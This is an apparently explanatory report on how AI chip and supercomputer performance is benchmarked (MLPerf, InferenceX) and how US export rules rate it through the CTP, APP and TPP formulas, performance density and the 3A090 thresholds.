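The GB300 first appeared in MLPerf Inference in September 2025. By April 2026, engineers had made the same product much faster. The table shows NVIDIA's figures for tokens per second per chip, which the company calculated by dividing each system's total by its number of chips. MLPerf does not treat this per-chip figure as a main measure.

| Test | September 2025 | April 2026 | Gain |
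|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, server | 2,907 | 8,064 | 2.8 times |
| DeepSeek-R1, offline | 5,842 | 9,821 | 1.7 times |
| Llama 3.1 405B, server | 170 | 259 | 1.5 times |
| Llama 3.1 405B, offline | 224 | 271 | 1.2 times |

NVIDIA attributes the DeepSeek-R1 gains mainly to two changes. Engineers wrote faster versions of the small programs that run on the chip, and merged some of these programs to move less data. They also divided incoming requests more evenly among the chips, so that fewer were idle while others finished. Nebius, a cloud company and NVIDIA customer, achieved the largest gain.

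Software therefore raised performance on one test in six months by more than the move from the GB300 to Vera Rubin raised it in training. Gains of this size are easiest on new hardware and new models, where engineers have had little time to remove inefficiencies. DeepSeek-R1 was new to MLPerf in September 2025. Llama 3.1 405B, an older and better understood model, gained much less. NVIDIA reports further gains of up to 1.6 times between April and September 2026. Intel's scores on an unchanged set-up of four graphics chips rose by up to 36% over the same period, according to Rißka.

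Changes to the rules can also raise scores. Version 6.1 began allowing speculative decoding in two interactive tests. The system predicts several tokens ahead and checks them all at once, which saves time when the predictions are right. Rißka puts the scores of September 2026 at about 5.7 times those of a year earlier, but that figure combines the effects of better software, newer chips and larger clusters.

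Training software improves as well. In the three months to June 2026, NVIDIA raised the speed of DeepSeek-V3 training on the GB300 from 1,298 to 1,648 TFLOP/s per chip, according to its own measurements rather than MLPerf scores. One change stopped the chips from repeatedly waiting for instructions from the server's main processor. Another sent data between chips during computation, so they spent almost no time waiting for transfers. Even then, the chip sustained only about a third of its theoretical 8-bit peak of roughly 5,000 TFLOP/s. Further gains may be possible, although training will never reach that peak.

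For an export rule, this means that a chip's benchmark score can change after the chip is sold. A GB300 that a distributor sold in September 2025 could do nearly three times as much work on one test by April 2026, with no change to its data sheet. A control formula gives the same result on both dates, so it fails to reflect the improvement.

### Continuous tests and tests of one operation

MLPerf Inference has a new round about every six months, but inference software changes faster than that. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, started a more frequent benchmark called InferenceMAX in October 2025 and later renamed it InferenceX. It began with NVIDIA and AMD chips and reran its tests every night with current public software, so an improvement could appear in the results within days. SemiAnalysis also publishes the test code. The chip makers help tune the software for their own products, so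 the results still depend partly on how much effort each company puts in.

InferenceX plots a curve of tokens per second per chip against tokens per second per user, instead of giving one score. A chip that leads at low speeds per user may fall behind at higher speeds, so getting a single number from such a benchmark requires first choosing a speed per user.

MLCommons has moved in a similar direction with MLPerf Endpoints, whose first results appeared in November 2026. It tests a system by sending a stream of requests to a running service, as customers would. Its tasks include ones done by AI agents, programs that take many steps to complete a job such as fixing a software bug. Koparkar compares NVIDIA's two newest systems running Kimi K3, a large open model, while giving each user at least 50 tokens per second. A system of 32 Vera Rubin chips produced 41,414 tokens per second, and one of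 48 GB300 chips produced 2,210.

Vera Rubin's output was 11 times as high as GB300's per watt and 28 times as high per chip. Those ratios are far larger than the twofold lead in training or the 3.7-fold lead in MLPerf Inference, partly because the GB300 system was handling only 48 requests at a time, one per chip, while the newer system handled 1,024. The older hardware may struggle to serve many users at that speed, or its software may not yet suit the task, but the figures do not show which. MLCommons had verified the GB300 result but had not yet reviewed Vera Rubin's.

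Tests of matrix multiplication avoid most of these complications by timing a single calculation. An engineer multiplies two square matrices with n rows each, which takes about 2n³ arithmetic operations, and divides that number by the time taken. The test runs on one chip, takes seconds and needs no AI model. It also measures the calculation that accounts for most of the arithmetic in training.

Chips can rank differently on measured performance than on advertised peak performance. In December 2024, SemiAnalysis published 16-bit measurements of NVIDIA's H100 and AMD's MI300X, using the software then available to the public. The H100 reached about 720 of its advertised 989 TFLOP/s, or 73%. The MI300X reached about 620 of its advertised 1,307 TFLOP/s, or 47%. The AMD chip was about 14% slower in the test, although its advertised peak was about a third higher. AMD has since improved its software,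 so this ranking may no longer hold.

The result of such a test is closer to a chip's useful speed than the chip's peak speed is, but it gives little information about a cluster. The test uses memory lightly when the matrices are large, and it does not use the links between chips. The result also varies with the size of the matrices and with how long the chip runs, because a hot chip slows down. HPL-MxP tests many chips together, but few AI companies publish results for it.

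### Gaps in participation

MLPerf, like the TOP500, depends on voluntary submissions, and a lack of them ended one of its suites, MLPerf HPC. The suite trained scientific AI models on supercomputers, including one that estimated properties of the universe from simulated distributions of matter and another that found extreme weather in climate simulations. It measured the time to train one model and also how many copies a whole machine could train at once. The second measure suited large shared systems. Versions 1.0 to 3.0 ran from 2021 to 2023, and MLCommons cancelled version 4.0 in 2024. Since then, MLPerf has had no suite for laboratories that combine simulation with AI, which include some of the sites that export officials care about most.

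The surviving suites have more entrants, but companies choose which tests to enter. In the June training round, only NVIDIA's chips had results on all seven tests, and four of those tests had no results from any other maker's chips. In the November training round, Google published a combined total of ten results on its own chips, called TPUs, and on NVIDIA chips (Google, 2026). It did not enter TPUs in the inference rounds of September 2025 and April 2026 (taekim, *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again*). The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* (2026) describes the April results of NVIDIA, AMD and Intel as only partly comparable, because each company used different models, scenarios and system sizes.

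Chinese chips are the most important absence for export control. None of the 24 organisations in the June training round was a Chinese chip maker. Earlier rounds did include Chinese chips. Alibaba entered its Hanguang 800 in the inference suite in 2019, and a research institute in Shenzhen submitted a training result for Huawei's Ascend 910 in 2020. The start-up Biren entered its BR104 in September 2022, about a month before the United States introduced its controls on AI chips.

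Chinese companies now have reasons not to submit results. As with the TOP500, an entry would inform foreign officials. Submitters must also let competitors review their code, and most of those competitors are American or sell American chips. Huawei, which has been on the US Entity List since 2019, risks tighter controls on its suppliers if it scores well and discouraging customers if it scores poorly.

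Independent measurements of Huawei's recent chips are scarce. Press reports in early 2025 said that DeepSeek's researchers had estimated the Ascend 910C's inference performance at about 60% of the H100's. The reports gave few details of the test, so others could not repeat it. DeepSeek had practical experience with both Huawei's and Nvidia's chips, which makes the estimate more credible than a guess from data sheets, but it is a single figure for an unspecified mix of workloads.

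Huawei itself has published more detailed figures. In a 2025 paper, engineers from Huawei and the Chinese company SiliconFlow tested DeepSeek-R1 on CloudMatrix384, a system that links 384 Ascend 910C chips. They reported 1,943 tokens per second per chip when generating text. The GB300 reached 2,907 with the same model in the MLPerf server test that year, but the two results cannot be used to measure the gap between the chips. Huawei's figure leaves out the chips that read users' requests, while NVIDIA's divides the output by all the chips in the system. The tests also used different requests and time limits, and no competitor reviewed Huawei's run.

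## The formulas for general-purpose computers

US export rules for general-purpose computers use formulas instead of benchmark scores, which depend on how well someone tuned the software and exist only if someone ran the test. From 1991 to 2006, exporters calculated a machine's Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Since April 2006 they have calculated its Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), in weighted teraflops (WT).

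### Four requirements for a rating

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) is the official manual for the newer formula. According to the guide, an export control rating must be easy to complete, independent of software, and open to government audit, and it must give a single number for a given computer.

The calculation has to be easy because exporters classify their own products. According to the guide, better compilers and tuning can double the speed of some applications, so if the rating depended on software, a computer could cross the threshold after its sale. Officials must also be able to repeat the calculation from documents in an audit. The regulations, as reproduced by CustomsMobile in August 2026, require applicants who want to send computers to a group of countries that includes China to support their figures with technical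 specifications and product brochures. The rating has to be a single number because the rule sets a single threshold.

With a formula, exporters don't have to run a benchmark such as HPL, but the result is only an upper limit on the hardware's performance. The guide calls the APP figure a "not to exceed" value and excludes memory and the movement of data in and out of the machine from the calculation.

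### How CTP worked

CTP covered every kind of digital computer, including machines that did no floating-point arithmetic. The 2001 version of *Category 4* of the Commerce Control List gives the method in three steps.

The exporter first divided the machine into computing elements, typically arithmetic units, and calculated how many operations each could complete per microsecond. A floating-point addition or multiplication counted as one operation. A whole-number addition usually counted as a third of an operation, and separate rules covered circuits that did only logic. If a unit could add and multiply at the same time, the exporter treated it as two elements.

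The exporter then adjusted each element's rate for precision, which the rule called word length:

Theoretical performance = rate × (1/3 + word length ÷ 96)

A 64-bit operation counted in full because 1/3 + 64/96 = 1. A 32-bit operation counted as two-thirds and a 16-bit operation as half. This discount for short numbers was milder than that in TPP, the present formula for AI chips, which counts a 16-bit operation as a quarter of a 64-bit one.

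Finally, the exporter combined the elements, starting with the fastest. If they shared memory, the fastest counted in full and every other element at 75%. If they had separate memories and exchanged data over links, the share fell as the machine grew:

| Position of the element, fastest first | Share of its performance that counted |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 to 32 | 75% |
| 33 to 64 | 60% |
| 65 to 256 | 45% |
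| 257 and above | 30% |

A machine with 1,000 such elements of 1,000 MTOPS each would rate about 353,000 MTOPS, roughly a third of their sum. The formula reduced the shares further for most elements with links slower than 20 million bytes per second. Unlike APP, CTP thus made some allowance for the difficulty of getting many processors to work together.

### Why the government abandoned CTP

The threshold in the 2001 list was 6,500 MTOPS. A hypothetical server of that period has four processors that share memory. Each runs at one billion ticks per second and completes one 64-bit addition and one 64-bit multiplication per tick. Not counting its whole-number circuits, the server has eight elements of 1,000 MTOPS each. Its rating is 1,000 + 7 × 0.75 × 1,000 = 6,250 MTOPS, just below the threshold.

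Now suppose the manufacturer changes the circuits so that each can do either one 64-bit operation or two 32-bit operations per tick. The rules required exporters to use the word length that gave the highest result. Each element is therefore rated at 2,000 × 2/3 = 1,333 MTOPS, and the server at 8,333. The server now exceeds the threshold, although it is no faster at the 64-bit arithmetic that warhead simulations typically use.

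By the mid-2000s, manufacturers had made changes of this kind to nearly every cheap processor to speed up video and sound. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated in 2006 that short-number arithmetic made computers with these processors look up to twice as capable for scientific work as they were.

The formula also treated different designs alike. A vector processor applies one instruction to a long list of numbers, and in the early 2000s vector supercomputers typically came closer to their peak performance on scientific programs than other machines did. CTP did not account for this. BIS concluded that CTP understated the performance of vector supercomputers relative to large groups of ordinary processors, and that it did not distinguish special-order machines from systems that anyone could assemble from parts.

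The allowance for slow links had also lost most of its effect. An element got full credit once its links reached 20 million bytes per second. The same 2001 list controlled separate equipment for linking computers only above 1.25 billion bytes per second, more than sixty times as fast, so the slower speed was presumably ordinary by then.

CTP gave a single number that did not depend on software, but it had also become hard to calculate. An exporter needed the execution time of the fastest instructions at every supported word length. To find out which elements could work at the same time, the exporter had to write out a sequence of instructions that respected every constraint in the processor's design. Some of this information was confidential, and an official without it could not audit the calculation. According to the guide, even experts who had it sometimes disagreed about the right value.

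Outside critics questioned the whole approach before the government did. In a 1995 study for the Commerce and Defense departments, Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart argued that a threshold makes sense only if important military applications need machines above it and governments can still control the supply of those machines. They judged that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already too widespread to control. GAO objected in 1998 that the study offered little empirical evidence for this judgement. But in December 2000 GAO itself called the system ineffective, reporting that MTOPS was outdated and that controls on individual machines could not stop a country from linking many uncontrolled ones. A better formula can fix only the first of these problems.

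ISTAC, the advisory committee for computing controls, developed the APP formula. In 2005 the United States and Japan proposed it to the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members accepted it unanimously.

### How APP works

APP counts only additions and multiplications on floating-point numbers of 64 bits or more. For each processor, the exporter calculates a rate R:

R = 64-bit operations per clock tick × clock frequency

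The exporter multiplies each rate by a weight W and adds up the results:

APP = W₁ × R₁ + W₂ × R₂ + … + Wₙ × Rₙ

W is 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others. With R in TFLOP/s, APP is in weighted teraflops (WT). The imaginary chip from the first section, with a 64-bit peak of 50 TFLOP/s, has an APP of 0.3 × 50 = 15 WT. In the guide, "processor" means a single core, even when a chip has several.

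The guide's example is a cluster of servers with AMD Opteron processors. Each core runs at 2.6 GHz and performs two operations per clock cycle, which gives 5.2 billion operations per second, or 0.0052 TFLOP/s. Multiplying by 0.3 gives 0.00156 WT per core. Each server has four cores, for a rating of 0.00624 WT. Because the servers are linked by Ethernet, the standard office network, the formula's rules give the whole cluster the same rating as one server, however many servers it contains.

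The Cray XT3 used Opteron cores of the same speed but linked them through Cray's own network, so all of them count toward its rating. With 4,096 cores, it rates 4,096 × 0.00156 = 6.39 WT. The table compares several of the guide's examples. Its peak figures are unweighted sums over all processors.

| Machine | Processors | Peak (TFLOP/s) | Processors that count | Weight | APP (WT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
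| Cray X1E | 1,024 | 18.5 | 1,024 | 0.9 | 16.6 |
| NEC SX-8 | 512 | 8.2 | 512 | 0.9 | 7.37 |
| Cray XT3 | 4,096 | 21.3 | 4,096 | 0.3 | 6.39 |
| IBM BlueGene/L | 4,096 | 11.5 | 4,096 | 0.3 | 3.44 |
| SGI Altix 4700 | 10,240 | 65.5 | 512 | 0.3 | 0.98 |

The Altix has by far the highest peak but the lowest rating. The SX-8, a vector machine, has less than half the XT3's peak but a higher rating.

The guide also includes rules for some cases that could otherwise invite manipulation. If a processor has several modes, the exporter uses the one with the highest rating. The exporter does not count spare processors that the customer's programs cannot access. Some manufacturers sold machines that ran faster once the customer paid an extra fee. The exporter rates such a machine as shipped, and recalculates the rating if the manufacturer later unlocks more speed.

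Most exporters can do this calculation from a public data sheet. The exceptions involve field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits the customer can reconfigure. An FPGA has no fixed number of operations per tick, so the guide relies on the manufacturer's experience. For the SRC-7, a computer that combined FPGAs with ordinary processors, the guide uses 50 operations per tick for each FPGA because tests had achieved that many. The rating for this type of machine therefore depends on measurement and on how well someone has programmed the chip.

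### Where the weights came from

The Bureau of Industry and Security chose 0.9 after an analysis of applications and HPL results. It called 0.3 a "rough approximation" of how other supercomputers performed relative to vector machines across a representative range of applications.

Only the ratio between the weights affects how machines rank, because regulators could offset any common factor by moving the threshold. Under the formula, one operation per second on a vector processor counts as much as three on any other processor.

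HPL results alone would not justify that ratio today. Fugaku has no vector processors as the formula defines them, yet it comes almost as close to its peak on HPL as the Earth Simulator, a vector machine, did in 2002. The difference between vector machines and others is larger on programs that need a lot of data for each calculation. Much of the vector machines' advantage came from fast memory, so the weight stands in for memory bandwidth, which the formula does not measure. The weight is a crude substitute. Fugaku reaches almost four times as large a share of its peak on HPCG as LineShine does, but both get a weight of 0.3 if LineShine's general-purpose processors also fall outside the definition of a vector processor.

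To count as a vector processor, a design must have built-in vector instructions, at least two vector units, and at least eight vector registers (small stores inside the processor) that each hold at least 64 numbers. Many current server processors do not qualify because their 512-bit registers hold only eight 64-bit numbers. The distinction between vector and non-vector processors mattered a great deal in 2006, but it therefore has little effect on most machines on sale now.

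### Which processors count together

APP adds up the performance of processors that share memory or that work together through specially designed hardware. It excludes combinations of processors linked by local networks or ordinary input/output connections. CTP had nearly the same rule. The guide interprets it to mean that processors linked by Ethernet, InfiniBand, PCI and other industry-standard connections do not have to be aggregated, while those linked by proprietary high-performance networks, such as SGI's NUMAlink, do.

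The Altix 4700 used both kinds of network. NUMAlink joined up to 512 processors into a node, and InfiniBand or Ethernet joined up to 20 nodes. Only one node counts towards the rating, so a machine with 10,240 processors rates 0.98 WT, the same as one with 512, instead of 19.7 WT. Using smaller nodes lowers the rating further. Under the 2006 threshold of 0.75 WT, a 512-processor node needed a licence for many destinations, but a 384-processor node rated 0.74 WT and fell below the threshold. Twenty of these smaller nodes joined by InfiniBand would have had 7,680 processors and the same rating.

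The rule is hard to defend as a measure of capability. It rates the Cray XT3 with 4,096 processors 1,024 times as high as an Ethernet cluster with the same number of similar processors, which it rates as a single server. Ethernet was slower than Cray's network, so some programs would have run far worse on the cluster, but even a cluster that lost 90% of its time to communication would do the work of about a hundred servers.

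The better argument for the rule is that governments can control proprietary systems more easily than clusters of ordinary servers. A buyer can order ordinary servers in small batches from several suppliers and connect them with parts that are available almost anywhere. To count the finished cluster, the exporter of each batch would have to know what the buyer had bought from its competitors. A proprietary network comes from one manufacturer, which knows how large a machine it is selling, so a licence requirement can have some effect. BIS said in 2006 that it wanted to concentrate on high-end proprietary systems.

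That argument was stronger when the fastest networks were also proprietary. Today the TOP500 list shows Microsoft's Eagle and JUPITER Booster using InfiniBand. Under the guide's interpretation, Eagle's APP is that of one of its servers, although Eagle ranks seventh in the world on HPL. El Capitan uses Slingshot, a network that HPE built by extending Ethernet. The guide's two categories do not clearly cover a network that is both proprietary and compatible with the industry standard.

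The rule still makes sense for ordinary servers, because refusing to license a finished cluster would achieve little if the buyer could get the parts elsewhere. It makes much less sense for clusters of advanced accelerators, because few companies make those chips. The government can control the chips themselves, and the newer US rules do so.

### The threshold since 2006

BIS set the first APP threshold at 0.75 WT. It based the figure on Defense and Energy department benchmarks and purchases, and on what countries of concern could already achieve. Some lower thresholds, mostly for US anti-terrorism controls, had no international equivalent, so officials converted them from the old unit. They looked for a chip whose CTP matched the old threshold, calculated its APP and rounded up. This method converted 6 MTOPS to 0.00001 WT.

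No fixed rate converts MTOPS into WT, because the two formulas count different things. *License Exceptions TSR and APP Levels*, a BIS table, lists one set of controls on software and technology whose range changed from 75,000–190,000 MTOPS to 0.04–0.1 WT, or about 1.9 million MTOPS per WT. The anti-terrorism threshold implies only 600,000, although rounding may explain part of the difference.

The main threshold then rose repeatedly. Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers* describes an increase in 2011. The Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2011 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2012) and *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016) contain two more. The latest increase, from 29 to 70 WT, took effect on 14 March 2023. The threshold is now 93 times the 2006 figure, equivalent to doubling about every two and a half years.

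The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) explains this last change almost entirely in commercial terms. Servers with 32 processor sockets were approaching 29 WT and would probably pass that limit with the latest chips. Banks, hospitals and other businesses wanted more database servers. Wassenaar members expected 70 WT to leave room for "a few years' growth", and BIS did not expect the number of licence applications to change. The rule does not discuss what a weapons designer could do with a machine between 29 and 70 WT, though the Commerce Department sent Congress the separate report that the 1997 law requires.

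Exporters can sometimes ship a computer rated above the threshold without applying for a licence. License Exception APP, a standing permission, covers exports of computers of any rating to Tier 1, a group of mostly friendly countries. Technology for making computers has separate limits. Under US law, a US company that shows a foreign employee how to design a computer has exported that knowledge, even if the employee works in California. The Bureau of Industry and Security permits this for nationals of most Tier 1 countries if the computer's APP is no more than 175 WT. For Tier 3, which includes countries of greater concern, the 2023 rule set the limit at 50 WT.

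### Rating a current processor

AMD (2026) published APP values for its EPYC server processors in an export compliance sheet in April. The highest is 5.391 WT, for the EPYC 9965. Dividing by the weight of 0.3 gives a 64-bit peak of about 18 TFLOP/s. The guide's BlueGene/L, with 4,096 processors, rates lower, at 3.44 WT. A server with two EPYC 9965s rates 10.8 WT, which is 14 times the 2006 threshold and about 15% of the present threshold of 70 WT. A machine would need 13 of these processors to exceed the present threshold.

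AMD's sheet also shows that manufacturers have some discretion even with a simple formula. The EPYC 4564P and the EPYC 9654 both use Zen 4 cores. The 4564P has 16 cores, an advertised top clock rate of 5.7 GHz and a rating of 0.657 WT, while the 9654 has 96 cores, a top rate of 3.7 GHz and a rating of 1.705 WT. If AMD used the top clock rate for both, it credited each core with 24 operations per tick in the 4564P but only 16 in the 9654. A likely explanation is that AMD counted some extra addition circuits for the 4564P but not for the 9654. The difference has no legal effect here because both chips are far below the threshold. But for a machine close to 70 WT, a 50% difference in the count could decide whether it needs a licence, and an auditor could not detect the difference from the rating alone.

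Intel explains that BIS amended its rules in November 2007 and introduced gigaflops (billions of floating-point operations per second) as a measure of processor performance. This measure supplemented APP. Some encyclopedia pages mistakenly state that it replaced APP, probably because of this amendment. Intel's compliance page, last reviewed in September 2026, gives both values for its processors.

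### Chips that rate zero

The formula assigns a rate of zero to any processor that cannot calculate with floating-point numbers of 64 bits or more. It does not count calculations with shorter numbers because they had inflated CTP. It also excludes whole-number arithmetic and logic.

The guide gives Sun's Fire T2000, a server from the mid-2000s, a rating of only 0.00011 WT, about a fourteenth of the rating of one Opteron core. The server's eight cores handled whole numbers well but shared one floating-point unit, and each core had to wait 26 clock cycles for a result. The guide therefore counts 8/26 of an operation per cycle.

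APP is a poor measure of a computer's code-breaking ability because it ignores whole-number and logical operations, which CTP counted. This omission matters less than it otherwise would because the control list also covers code-breaking equipment by its function, in a separate category for information security.

No such alternative existed for AI when APP came into force. The guide did cover accelerators, rating a hypothetical server in which an ordinary four-core processor is attached to a chip with 64 arithmetic engines. The attached chip accounts for 89% of the total, but its engines work at 64 bits. Some AI chips have no 64-bit circuits, so even a thousand of them have an APP of zero. A rack of 72 chips that each reached 1 TFLOP/s at 64 bits would rate at most 21.6 WT, less than a third of the threshold, regardless of its speed at 4 or 8 bits.

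AI chips with more 64-bit hardware can exceed the threshold. NVIDIA's Rubin delivers 33 TFLOP/s at 64 bits, which contributes 9.9 WT. Eight Rubins joined by NVIDIA's own links would rate 79 WT if those links count as specially designed hardware. If the eight chips were connected only by standard PCI, their ratings would not have to be added together.

Emulated 64-bit arithmetic makes the boundary less certain. Counting the 200 TFLOP/s that NVIDIA reports for emulated matrix multiplication would raise the rating of one Rubin chip from 9.9 to 60 WT. The formula allows a fraction of a result per clock cycle for operations that take many cycles, so someone could argue that emulated arithmetic should count, even on a chip with no 64-bit circuits. But the rating would then depend on the quality of the software, contrary to one of the 2006 guide's four requirements. The guide has no example that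 settles the question.

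## The formula for AI chips

APP counts only arithmetic at 64 bits or longer, so it is a poor measure of AI hardware. NVIDIA's H100 performs 67 TFLOP/s at 64 bits, counting its matrix circuits, so its APP is 0.3 × 67 = 20 WT. The H800, a version of the same chip that NVIDIA made for the Chinese market, performs only 1 TFLOP/s at 64 bits, so its APP is 0.3 WT. The H100's APP is therefore 67 times the H800's, even though both chips perform AI arithmetic at the same speed, 989 TFLOP/s at 16 bits. A chip with no 64-bit circuits has an APP of zero.

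Any APP threshold low enough to cover the H800 would also have covered a large part of the ordinary server market. AMD's EPYC 9965, a general-purpose server processor, rates 5.4 WT, eighteen times as much as the H800.

### The two-part test of October 2022

As the Bureau of Industry and Security first wrote it in October 2022, entry 3A090 covered a chip only if it met both of these conditions:

- Its arithmetic rate, in trillions of operations per second (TOPS), multiplied by the bit length of the operations, was at least 4,800.
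- It could exchange data with other chips, not counting memory chips, at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more, adding both directions together.

NVIDIA's A100, then the most widely used AI chip, performs 312 TFLOP/s at 16 bits. That gives 312 × 16 = 4,992, which is 4% above the threshold. The links between A100s carry 600 GB/s, exactly the bandwidth threshold. BIS probably chose both thresholds with this chip in mind.

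The second condition had a technical basis, because training a large model requires fast links among many chips. But a manufacturer could avoid the control by making a chip that failed either condition, and slowing the links made a chip much less of a compromise than slowing its arithmetic. NVIDIA slowed the links twice, with the A800 in late 2022 and the H800 in 2023.

| Chip | Rate at 16 bits (TFLOP/s) | Rate × bit length | Links between chips (GB/s) | Met both conditions |
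|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 400 | No |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 900 | Yes |
| H800 | 989 | 15,824 | 400 | No |

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) describes the chips in these export versions as basically identical to the originals, apart from the slower links and the H800's lower 64-bit speed. The October 2022 chip test did not require the cut in 64-bit speed, which NVIDIA may have made because of the older rule for computers. If NVIDIA's links count as specially designed hardware, a server with eight H100s has an APP of about 160 WT, far above the threshold for computers, while one with eight H800s has 2.4 WT.

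The slower links are a fairly small handicap for buyers. Suppose a group of H100s calculates for 0.04 seconds and exchanges results for 0.01 seconds in each cycle. With links of 400 GB/s instead of 900, the exchange takes 0.0225 seconds and the cycle takes 0.0625 seconds instead of 0.05, so each chip does 20% less work per second. A buyer could make up most of the loss with about 25% more chips, and programmers can hide part of it by sending data while the chips calculate. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s, which have the slower links.

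### Objections to the 2022 test

The Bureau of Industry and Security received 43 comments on the October 2022 rule. The complaints about 3A090 concern the two-part test that preceded the present formula, and most are about how to do the calculation.

One commenter pointed out that the rule did not define "operations" and that the industry had no consistent definition. The definition could decide whether a chip needed a licence, because AI chips combine a multiplication and an addition into one step. The A100 rates 4,992 if that step counts as two operations and 2,496 if it counts as one. The Bureau of Industry and Security agreed that the calculation was ambiguous.

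Another commenter worried that the rule's mention of "bit-manipulation operations, and/or bitwise operations" could cover any data processing, including the work of a network router. BIS replied that it had not meant to control telecommunications equipment and would not classify a router as a computer. BIS thus excluded routers by product type and did not narrow the measure itself.

A third objection concerned programmable chips, which have no inherent computing capability until a customer configures them. The commenter suggested that BIS write a practical manual or use the measures that other entries already applied to such chips. BIS considered writing a guide, as it had for APP, but simplified the entry instead.

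Exporters also asked how the new test related to APP, because some computers could exceed both thresholds. BIS answered that 3A090 and its counterpart for computers, 4A090, are based on the performance of a single chip, while APP adds up the performance of many processors. BIS created a separate paragraph, 4A003.z, for computers that belong under the older entry but also reach the newer thresholds.

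When a commenter asked for a precise definition of the data transfer rate, BIS replied that it was keeping the transfer rate condition in the revised entry, but the revised entry has no such condition.

### Total Processing Performance

BIS published the revised entry in October 2023, and it took effect on 17 November. By then the Bureau of Industry and Security had learned that chips outside the 2022 control could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability". Removing the transfer condition brought the A800 and H800 under control. The revision also replaced the old arithmetic test with Total Processing Performance (TPP):

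TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate steps per second, in trillions. A multiply-accumulate step, D = A × B + C, multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. Matrix multiplication consists entirely of such steps. To multiply the row (2, 3) by the column (4, 5), a chip calculates 2 × 4 + 0 = 8 and then 3 × 5 + 8 = 23.

The factor of 2 is there because data sheets count each step as two operations, one multiplication and one addition. An exporter can therefore usually take the advertised TFLOP/s or TOPS as 2 × MacTOPS and multiply it by the bit length. The H100's 989 TFLOP/s at 16 bits corresponds to 494.5 trillion steps per second:

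2 × 494.5 × 16 = 989 × 16 = 15,824

At 8 bits the H100 performs 1,979 TFLOP/s, and 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, which is the same apart from rounding.

The factor of 2 is easy to apply twice or to leave out. The 2024 paper *Whack-a-Chip* calculates the TPP of an NVIDIA graphics chip from a data-sheet rate of 330.3 TFLOP/s at 16 bits. It labels that rate MacTOPS, although the rate already includes the factor of 2, and then leaves the factor out of the formula. The two errors cancel, so the result of about 5,285 is correct. An exporter who made only the first error would get 10,570.

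Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) reprints the full entry with its technical notes, which settle most of the other choices:

- If a chip works at several bit lengths, the exporter uses the one that gives the highest TPP.
- If the two numbers in a multiplication have different lengths, the longer one counts.
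- The exporter adds up the TPP of all processing units on the chip.
- The rate is the theoretical maximum, which the notes assume to be the highest figure in the manufacturer's manual or brochure.
- The exporter uses the rate for dense matrices, without any gain from skipping zeros.

The definition of a multiply-accumulate step resolves the complaint about "operations", though less completely for programmable chips, which the entry explicitly covers. Exporters can use the manufacturer's published maximum, but that number still depends on which configuration the manufacturer assumed.

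### Performance density

A threshold on TPP alone would leave a simple way around it. Imagine that a manufacturer divides the H100's design into four equal chips. Each would have a TPP of 3,956, below 4,800, and four of them together would have the H100's full arithmetic rate. BIS added performance density in 2023 to stop customers from buying a larger number of smaller chips in this way:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

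A die is a single piece of silicon, and one packaged chip may contain several. The H100's die measures 814 mm², so its performance density is 15,824 ÷ 814 = 19.4. Each of the four smaller chips would have a quarter of the TPP on a quarter of the area, so its density would also be 19.4, and any density threshold that covers the H100 would cover it too.

Only logic dies with non-planar transistors count towards the area. In these transistors, the channel that carries the current stands up from the surface instead of lying flat. Manufacturers have used them for advanced chips since roughly the 16-nanometre generation. Memory dies and logic dies from older processes are excluded. If they counted, a manufacturer could halve the H100's density by adding 814 mm² of cheap, older silicon to the package.

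However, the area includes circuits that are switched off. If a manufacturer disables half of the arithmetic circuits on an advanced die, the TPP falls by half while the area stays the same, so the density also falls by half. This makes it easy to adapt an existing design for export, although the manufacturer still has to pay for the unused silicon.

### The thresholds

The table gives every threshold in 3A090.a and 3A090.b, with six NVIDIA chips for comparison. The figures in brackets are each chip's TPP and performance density, calculated from its advertised rate and die size.

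| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a.1 | 4,800 or more | Any | H100 (15,824; 19.4), A100 (4,992; 6.0) |
| 3A090.a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | L4 (1,936; 6.6) |
| 3A090.b.1 | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | L40 (2,897; 4.8) |
| 3A090.b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 | A40 (2,395; 3.8) |
| Neither | | | V100 (2,000; 2.5) |

The L4 has less than half the A100's TPP but belongs in the stricter group because its circuits are denser. The V100, from 2017, has a slightly higher TPP than the L4 but is uncontrolled because its die is nearly three times as large. The A100 is just above the thresholds for both TPP and density, exceeding the density threshold of 5.92 by 2%.

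In b.1, the lower density limit of 1.6 rarely matters. Chip factories cannot print a die much larger than about 850 mm², so any single-die chip with a TPP of 2,400 has a density of at least 2.8. Only a package with several large dies could have a density below 1.6.

These thresholds have not changed since October 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026), an April amendment, changed only dates in a note to the entry. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary of the November rule, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), also lists no changes to the thresholds.

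BIS divided the chips into two groups because it saw different degrees of risk. Paragraph 3A090.a covers the most powerful data-centre chips, and 3A090.b covers weaker ones that a "sufficiently well-resourced actor" could still use to train large AI systems. Under the 2023 rule, an exporter could ship the weaker group to China without a licence if it notified the government first and received no objection within 25 days.

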